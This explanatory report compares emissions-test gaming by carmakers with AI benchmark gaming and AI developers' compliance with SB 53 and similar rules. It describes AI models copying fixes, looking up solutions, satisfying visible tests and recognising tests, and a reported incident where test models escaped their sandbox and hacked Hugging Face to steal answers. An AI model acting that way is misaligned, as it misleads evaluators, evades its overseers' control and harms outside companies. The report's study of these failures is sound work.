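From September 2017, Europe required new car models to pass a road test before approval, and two years later it extended the requirement to all new cars. A technician drives for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, on city, rural and motorway roads, with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. The laboratory limit for diesels stayed at 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. On the road, regulators at first allowed 2.1 times that amount, or 168 milligrams, then 1.43 times, and from 2023 1.1 times for new models.

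Emissions fell quickly. In 2016 the British government found that diesels approved under the then-current Euro 6 standard emitted an average of about 500 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road, more than six times the limit. In 2019 the German motoring club ADAC found that diesels approved under the road test emitted 76 per cent less NOx than earlier Euro 6 models. The two studies used different cars and methods, but sampling is unlikely to explain a fall this large. Makers achieved it largely with existing equipment, such as urea injection, which suggests that protecting the engine had not required such high emissions. The ICCT estimated in 2023 that about 13 million older diesels with extreme NOx emissions were still on European roads.

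American road tests of trucks were less successful because the rule counted only stretches of at least 30 seconds in which the engine was working fairly hard. The EPA later found that these made up less than a tenth of typical driving data. Trucks moving slowly through cities could emit several times the limit without failing. Road tests can therefore also miss pollution if their rules exclude ordinary conditions. In December 2022 the agency adopted a method that also counts idling and slow driving.

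### The gap in carbon dioxide figures

For carbon dioxide (CO2), the EU instead gives each maker a target for the average emissions of its new cars and calculates that average from laboratory results. A maker can therefore get closer to its target by building cars that emit less or by getting better test results from the same cars. Under the old European test, makers did a lot to improve test results alone, much of it lawfully. The gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions more than quadrupled from 2001, and CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that less than half of the reductions on paper had happened in practice.

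A more realistic laboratory test replaced the old one in 2017. The campaign group Transport & Environment alleged in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that makers planned to exploit the change by inflating their results on the new test. Future targets would be percentage cuts from those results, so higher results would make the targets easier to meet. The table shows how far real-world CO2 exceeded the official figures.

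| Cars registered in | Type of car | Gap | Source of real-world data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (old test) | All | 42% | Several sources, including drivers and company fleets |
| 2018 (new test) | Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid | About 8% | Drivers' reports |
| 2022 (new test) | Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid | About 14% | Drivers' reports |
| 2021 (new test) | Petrol | 24% | On-board fuel meters |
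| 2021 (new test) | Diesel | 18% | On-board fuel meters |
| 2021 (new test) | Plug-in hybrid | 265% | On-board fuel meters |
| 2023 (new test) | Plug-in hybrid | 400% | On-board fuel meters |

The first figure comes from Auto Express' *Real-world and official fuel economy gap grows*. The next two come from the ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024), which used drivers' reports on about 162,600 cars from a German website. Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reported the carmakers' association's objection that these data were "not fully representative" and that only the fuel meters compulsory in new cars since 2021 could settle the matter. The meters showed a larger gap. The petrol and diesel figures for 2021 are from the European Commission's meter readings of 600,000 cars, reported in Auto Express' *Real-world car emissions and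 fuel economy are 20% worse than advertised figures*. Drivers' reports and meter readings are not directly comparable, but both figures in the increase from 8 to 14 per cent come from the same source.

Plug-in hybrids have by far the largest gap. EVMagz reported the figures in the table from a 2026 ICCT study, which used meter data from about 8 million cars of all types. The test measures a plug-in hybrid once with a charged battery and once with an empty one, then combines the results using a "utility factor" *U*, the share of driving that regulators expect to rely mainly on the battery:

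official CO2 = *U* × (CO2 with charged battery) + (1 − *U*) × (CO2 with empty battery)

Suppose a car emits nothing with a charged battery and 180 grams per kilometre with an empty one. If *U* is 80 per cent, its official figure is 36 grams. If its owner drives on electricity only 30 per cent of the time, it emits 126 grams, three and a half times as much. Particle.news' *Real-World Data Show Plug-In Hybrids Use About Four Times the Fuel Claimed* summarises an analysis of about a million plug-in hybrids, which found that owners drove on electricity only 25 to 31 per cent of the time. The cars also burned about 3 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres even in their mainly electric mode, so the real gap is wider than in this example.

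The ICCT put the average gap between plug-in hybrids' official and on-road CO2 emissions at 99 grams per kilometre in 2021 to 2023, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026). With about 840,000 new cars sold a year, each driven 240,000 kilometres over its life, every year's sales add about 20 million tonnes of CO2 that the official figures leave out. Makers can benefit from this without a defeat device by selling cars that suit a generous assumption in the rule. The cars count towards their targets at the official value whether or not drivers plug them in.

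The EU has begun to correct the assumption. For a car with an electric range of 60 kilometres, it planned to cut the utility factor from about 80 per cent to 54 per cent for models approved from 2025, and to 34 per cent from 2027. The official CO2 figure for one BMW X1 would rise from 45 grams per kilometre to 96 and then 122, without any change to the car. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles* (2026), from Germany's Oeko-Institut, warned against weakening the planned cuts.

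## How have AI benchmark scores been gamed?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. It lets anyone compare AI models under the same conditions, roughly as the laboratory cycle does for cars. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real bug reports and change requests from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, the project's own tests check it, and the score is the share of tasks the model passes.

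A preference leaderboard ranks models by people's votes rather than by their answers to fixed questions. On the best-known one, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to be preferred about 64 per cent of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51 per cent.

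No law requires a developer to score well on benchmarks, but customers consider the scores. AI companies put coding scores in their launch announcements, and a survey of 100 chief information officers found that benchmark results had become a routine part of choosing a model, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). Measuring models has also become a business. Arena's paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), and some of that income comes from model developers it ranks. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion that October, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

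### Publishing the best of many tries

A developer can raise its expected score without improving its models by testing several and publishing only the best result. Suppose each model has a true score of 1200, but because the number of votes is limited, its measured score is equally likely to be 1190 or 1210. A developer that tests one model will publish 1200 on average. If it tests two and publishes the better result, it publishes 1190 only when both score low, which happens one time in four. The average is then 0.25 × 1190 + 0.75 × 1210 = 1205. With five models, it is about 1209.

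Real errors look more like a bell curve. If their standard deviation is σ, the expected best score is 1200 + *c*σ, where *c* is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for this practice on Chatbot Arena. Their data covered 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. For the first three months of 2025, they found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, which was preparing to launch Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including Arena's separate vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

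In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants. In a test on the real leaderboard, two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

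LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It objected that the spread of scores in the paper's simulation was arbitrary. It also said that the two identical models' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was noise.

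The two estimates differ because they imply different amounts of variation among the variants' scores. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies about 5. LMArena was estimating the effect of luck in the voting. The researchers' simulation also let the variants differ in how much voters liked them, and new votes do not remove that advantage. LMArena can fairly reply that a developer should release the version people prefer, although a version that pleases Arena's voters may be no better at other work. Its point about noise is weaker, because a developer that picks the higher of two noisy scores gains from the noise. At the time, LMArena published a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those cast before its release, so lucky early votes could raise the score that a company advertised at launch.

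Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They argued that only favoured providers knew they could test many variants. LMArena answered that any provider could do so, capacity permitting, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

The version of the policy published by LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard with the University of California, Berkeley, let developers test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. It did not specify how many models they could test. Meta and Google used this gap with the operator's knowledge, which makes this closer to intended use than to creative compliance, but the leaderboard's readers did not know. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena's first response ignored the main problem, which was that the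 arrangement encouraged companies to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best.

### Llama 4: one version tested, another released

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, cited the score of a different version, "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Meta disclosed the difference in small print, where it described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality".

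LMArena responded within days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the votes and the answers behind them, and added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard. According to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, that version came 32nd, below models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that had been out for months.

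Meta said that it experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also happened to do well on LMArena. Neowin reported that an executive denied the company had manipulated its scores. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta, but his statement is an admission by a senior insider, and it covers more than one leaderboard. No court or regulator has ruled on the episode.

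Meta was allowed to submit a customised Llama 4 model to LMArena for testing, but the model's public ranking probably broke a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. However, the 2024 policy said that the public leaderboard would list only models that outsiders could use, and the chat version does not seem to have qualified. That rule governed what LMArena listed, though, and LMArena had listed the model. Meta's announcement was accurate but misleading to anyone who read it quickly, much like the statements that Widen criticised in finance.

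### Training on the questions

Developers train models on text and code from the web, which can include benchmark questions and answers. This is called contamination, and it can raise a score whether or not anyone intended it, because the model may reproduce an answer from its training data instead of working it out.

The clearest recent evidence is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The benchmark's tasks come from public code that many developers use for training. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the original programmers' fixes, or specific details of the task descriptions, for some tasks. OpenAI did not show how many points each model gained from this, or that any developer deliberately trained on the benchmark.

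Faulty tests gave an advantage to models that had memorised the original fixes. OpenAI asked engineers to review 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. Some tests accepted only a particular way of writing the fix, and others checked for features that the task description never mentioned. A model could therefore solve the stated problem and still fail, and remembering the original fix could help it pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not require, and in its written reasoning the model recalled which software release had introduced the setting.

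OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July OpenAI found that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra notes that by then OpenAI and Anthropic were both still publishing their coding scores, but with footnotes about memorisation.

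Training on close copies of the questions is harder to detect, because a search for the exact wording will miss them. In July 2026 outsiders found reworded test questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, in the training data of Soofi S, a model from a German consortium. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that the consortium had meant to include only practice questions. By its own account, the consortium made an honest mistake, which it traced to the way a data-sharing site stores GPQA and documented in a revised report. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the consortium had published its data. Most leading developers don't publish theirs, so anyone checking their models has to rely on indirect methods like OpenAI's.

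A developer can also train on material that resembles a test without copying any question. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to its human voters. No rule prohibited such training, and LMArena gave developers some of the data, so the practice resembles lawfully tuning an engine for the speeds used in an emissions test.

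### Scoring points without doing the task

Newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. An agent may interfere with the scoring or find the answers while it works. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated system to look for such weaknesses in ten popular agent benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. The researchers then used the system to repair four of the better-designed benchmarks, and the share of tasks the system could exploit fell from nearly 100 per cent to under 10 per cent.

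Those figures show how easily someone could inflate a score, but they don't measure how many published scores are inflated. At least one is known to have been. IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench, but the model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from fixes in the projects' own records.

In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test records for similar conduct. On a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found three instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 looking up the solution online. On SWE-bench Verified, a smaller OpenAI model passed five of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common.

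Benchmark designers can make attempts to game the scoring nearly useless. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks and scored the finished work on a separate system, using cases the models had never seen. The researchers found attempts to exploit the scoring in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3 per cent. Tampering with the grader never raised a score. Eight other attempts earned some points, which the researchers cancelled, but keeping those points would not have changed any model's rank.

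On average, the models scored 18 points higher on the examples they could see than on the hidden ones, a gap that had little to do with cheating. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon the gap was 35 points, and it would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if only the visible examples had counted. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that some models may have learned in training to satisfy whatever tests they can see. Taking the best of eight attempts at each task also added 13.7 to 18.3 points for the seven strongest models, so a score means little unless the developer says how many attempts were made.

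### How the rules have changed

Arena has changed its rules most where Llama 4 exposed a problem. The table compares the earlier rules with Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

| Question | Until spring 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many private variants may a developer test? | Policy silent | Several, if Arena has capacity |
| Do votes from before release count? | Yes, towards the first published score | Yes, but the score is "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive |
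| Can an unreleased model be listed? | No | Yes, if the developer promises release within two weeks and confirms in writing that the two versions are identical |

If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. A developer that repeated what Meta did would now break an explicit rule. The "preliminary" label also applies more broadly than LMArena's first proposal, which covered only developers that had tested more than ten models at once.

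The changes do less to address selection. Singh and colleagues asked the operator to publish every private result and limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. Arena did neither, so a developer may still test many versions and keep the weaker results to itself. New votes will gradually remove the part of the developer's advantage that came from luck. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but the 2026 policy mentions only "a fraction of the data collected".

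For fixed benchmarks, the main response to contamination has been to keep the questions private. OpenAI now pays experts to write new ones. Secrecy helps if an independent body holds the questions, but outsiders have little way to check a test that a developer writes and marks itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1 per cent on an internal coding benchmark, against 68.5 for the previous model, and published nothing about how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Ganhotra proposes that every score come with a record of what reviewers checked, what they removed and how they tested for leaked answers, but nobody has the authority to require this of all developers.

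### When a model recognises the test

Some models can now detect that they are probably being tested, although nobody designed them to. Their training text includes many benchmarks and discussions of benchmarks, and test questions often look different from ordinary requests. While working on the "edit_only" task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." According to IT之家, Arena said when it announced new funding in October 2026 that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects it is being tested.

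This differs from Volkswagen's defeat device, which engineers wrote and investigators could find in the code. A model's ability to recognise a test comes from training and is spread across billions of learned numbers, so there may be no comparable piece of code to find. Recognising a test is also harmless if it doesn't change how the model behaves. GPT-5.2 had only guessed, correctly, that someone would check its work.

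If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will mislead people much as a defeat device does, even though its developer may have done nothing wrong. A ban that depends on the designer's purpose, like the English court's definition for cars, would probably not cover such a model. A developer that discovered the difference in behaviour and kept advertising the score would have a much weaker excuse.

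## Have AI developers followed only the wording of safety and disclosure rules?

Developers choose which benchmark scores to publish, but some laws now require companies to disclose how they check their AI systems. Courts have rarely interpreted these laws, so most of what follows concerns disputed readings rather than proven breaches. One of the earliest applies to employers that use hiring software, and those employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

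### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool to choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers tools that can "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. The city's rules narrow this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

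Coverage therefore depends on how an employer describes its procedures, as *Null Compliance* (2024) points out. The law applies if an employer gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 35 per cent and a work sample 25 per cent. If the employer swaps the first two weights, the law no longer applies, although the software still influences who gets the job.

For the study, 155 students searched for the required documents as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say that the other employers had broken the law, because an employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software fell outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because outsiders could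 count the employers that complied but not those that did not. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American officials treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

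An employer that did this was breaking the law rather than following only its wording, but it may have judged that breaking the law would cost less than complying. The largest fine, $1,500 a day, comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case built on a published audit could cost much more.

The risk of a fine was also small. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline to test the complaints system, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department. The department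 has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### SB 53 lets developers write their own rules

California's SB 53 leaves less room for argument about who is covered. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which also have yearly revenue above $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must:

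- publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and comply with it;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally;
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger.

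A large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for them.

The statute lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but it doesn't set those thresholds. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that dislikes one of its promises can therefore lawfully rewrite it, which is usually easier than finding a loophole.

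Legislators knew they were giving developers this freedom. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a design in which companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. But California's legislators cut back the checking. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they responded to opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered.

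The International Court of Justice judged Japan's whaling against Japan's own stated objectives. SB 53 judges AI developers in much the same way, which gives them an incentive to state their objectives vaguely. The first public dispute under the law concerned a fairly specific promise that OpenAI had made before the law existed.

### February 2026: "in conjunction with"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's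 new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

That reply depended on how OpenAI read its framework in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that it could seem to require the safeguards for "any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity". But OpenAI said it meant to require them only when such capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release.

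The exception was hard to check because OpenAI had no good test for it. The company wrote in the card that it lacks "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on substitutes. The card also describes the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". It reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, saw the model continue to make progress after tens of hours of work. In OpenAI's favour, an outside security company found that the model solved none of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and OpenAI's own safety advisers agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

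OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, but it left out the safeguards because it had no evidence of autonomy. If it had treated its uncertainty about autonomy as cautiously, it would have needed the safeguards. OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledges in the card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

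A tax court unsure what a statute means can ask what Parliament intended. Here the company had written the rule it had to obey, so its account of its intent was useful evidence but also served its own interests. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court or regulator has said which reading is right.

### September 2026: the missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and described it as the company's framework under SB 53. The policy also summarises how OpenAI meets the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as its "own approach", including where that goes beyond the law. The table compares the two policies. Its first column draws on Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*,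 and, for loss of control, on the Midas Project.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of cyber capability | "Critical" | "Tier 3", defined in similar words |
| Response to excessive risk | At Critical, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk |
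| Loss of human control over a model | No assessment | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |

If only the second document is binding under SB 53, OpenAI's most explicit promise to stop development is now voluntary. A lawyer could dispute this, because the legal framework says the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to write a separate document, since it had to meet both California and EU requirements.

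In September, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not used the new tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the safety reports for a preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself and for GPT-6 Astra assigned no tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 during the year. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation of our approach" and said the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI had published ratings under the older Preparedness Framework, including a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity.

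The legal framework's wording gives OpenAI a partial defence. It says that the company estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". OpenAI promises to document the results in a model report and to publish "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting", but does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. It could argue that it assigned tiers privately and gave the public equivalent information under the older framework. This argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, because the highest level means nearly the same thing in both frameworks.

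The defence is much weaker for loss of control, though the allegation remains unproven. OpenAI says in its legal framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they make under their frameworks. If OpenAI assessed these models for loss of control, it had to publish a summary; otherwise, it would have to explain why an assessment was not "appropriate and practicable". SB 53 allows developers to put the information in a larger document, so OpenAI might have published the summary under another name, but the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment of this risk.

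### What other developers did with their promises

Most of the complaints under SB 53 have been against OpenAI, partly because it publishes detailed documents that critics can compare with its conduct. Before the law took effect, other developers had tested the limits of voluntary promises.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. It had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. Google said the release was "experimental" and the card would follow when the model became generally available. People used the model for about three weeks before Google published a short card. This was a change of category, a common way to get around a rule, although it only delayed the disclosure. The "experimental" label would be less useful under SB 53, which requires a report as soon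 as a developer makes a new model available to others. But the statute exempts access given mainly for "developing or evaluating" a model, and a company could try to describe a public trial that way.

In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relaxed one of its own security rules before it had to meet it. The rule listed the attackers that its security for such models had to withstand, and the new version left out some insiders with access to its systems. Anthropic published the change. SB 53 would permit the same step today if the developer published a justification, so outsiders could see that a developer had lowered its standard but could not hold it to the old one.

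xAI, Elon Musk's company, published a draft framework in February 2025 that applied only to future models not yet in development. It said that it would revise the document within three months, missed that deadline and published the new version in August. In the meantime it had released a major model, Grok 4, without a safety report. The draft's limited scope is an example of careful wording, but xAI's missed deadline was simply a broken promise.

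These cases show that OpenAI is not the only developer to have relabelled a release, revised a promise or limited its scope. They involve different kinds of conduct and do not establish how common creative compliance is across the industry.

### An attack that California did not require anyone to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Nolan, the models broke out of their test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. This was an extreme case of an agent scoring points without doing the task, and it harmed another company.

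The attack revived the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks like the long-range autonomy OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. He thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the Preparedness Framework, but that OpenAI might be able to avoid that rating. The definition refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer questions about the rating. It called the incident "unprecedented" and promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

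*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute's four definitions of a critical safety incident largely explain why.

| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers it runs on), or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury | No known injury |
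| Harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage | No known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

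The fourth definition comes closest because it requires no injury. The models got past OpenAI's controls. The test was meant to measure hacking, and there is no sign that OpenAI designed it to make the models deceive their developer. But someone would still have to show that the models used deception, not just technical skill, and that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A regulator could reasonably have decided either way.

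If the state was right, OpenAI had no duty to report, so it did not evade one. The gap exists because legislators defined most incidents by physical injury or enormous losses. The same act's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which includes unauthorised access to a model's weights even if it damages only property.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a developer to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The developer could still have disputed whether the increase was demonstrable, but it could not have declined to report on the grounds that no one was injured.

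The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, addresses cyberattacks more directly. Signatories must report serious incidents involving their models to the European Commission's AI Office. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that expressly includes cyberattacks. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description even though nobody was hurt, so it could require a report to the AI Office but not to California's authorities. The EU code comes closer to covering what a regulator needs to know, because it includes events that might precede a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself.

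In August OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company that wanted to preserve a loophole would not usually ask legislators to tighten the law, but supporting a future amendment is easier than volunteering information now, and the state soon accused OpenAI of withholding information. Ziosi also concludes that California needs to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents.

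### Models that stay inside the company

One of the models in the attack had not been released, and disclosure laws are much less strict for such models. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. If only its own staff use the model, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from that use. The summary is confidential and is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

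Because of the word "any", the clause requires a developer to send the assessments it makes but does not itself require it to make one. Another clause partly fills this gap by requiring the published framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that models get round its oversight. The developer must follow that description but decides how demanding to make it. OpenAI says that its legal framework covers externally deployed models and "in some cases" internal ones, without saying which cases.

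The EU's rules have a similar weakness. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market. According to its preamble, the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore postpone some public duties by keeping its strongest model in-house and still use it to write code and run experiments. Developers have good reasons to test models before releasing them, so a long period of internal use is not evidence that they are avoiding the rules. But the attack on Hugging Face shows that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it.

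### Why the Attorney General used older laws

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, demanded information from OpenAI about a series of incidents, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He said poor security made the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

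California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while telling the public that it kept them under strict control. It describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days, and says OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. It also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If most of the losses of control also fell outside SB 53's definitions, that law did not entitle the state to a report on them.

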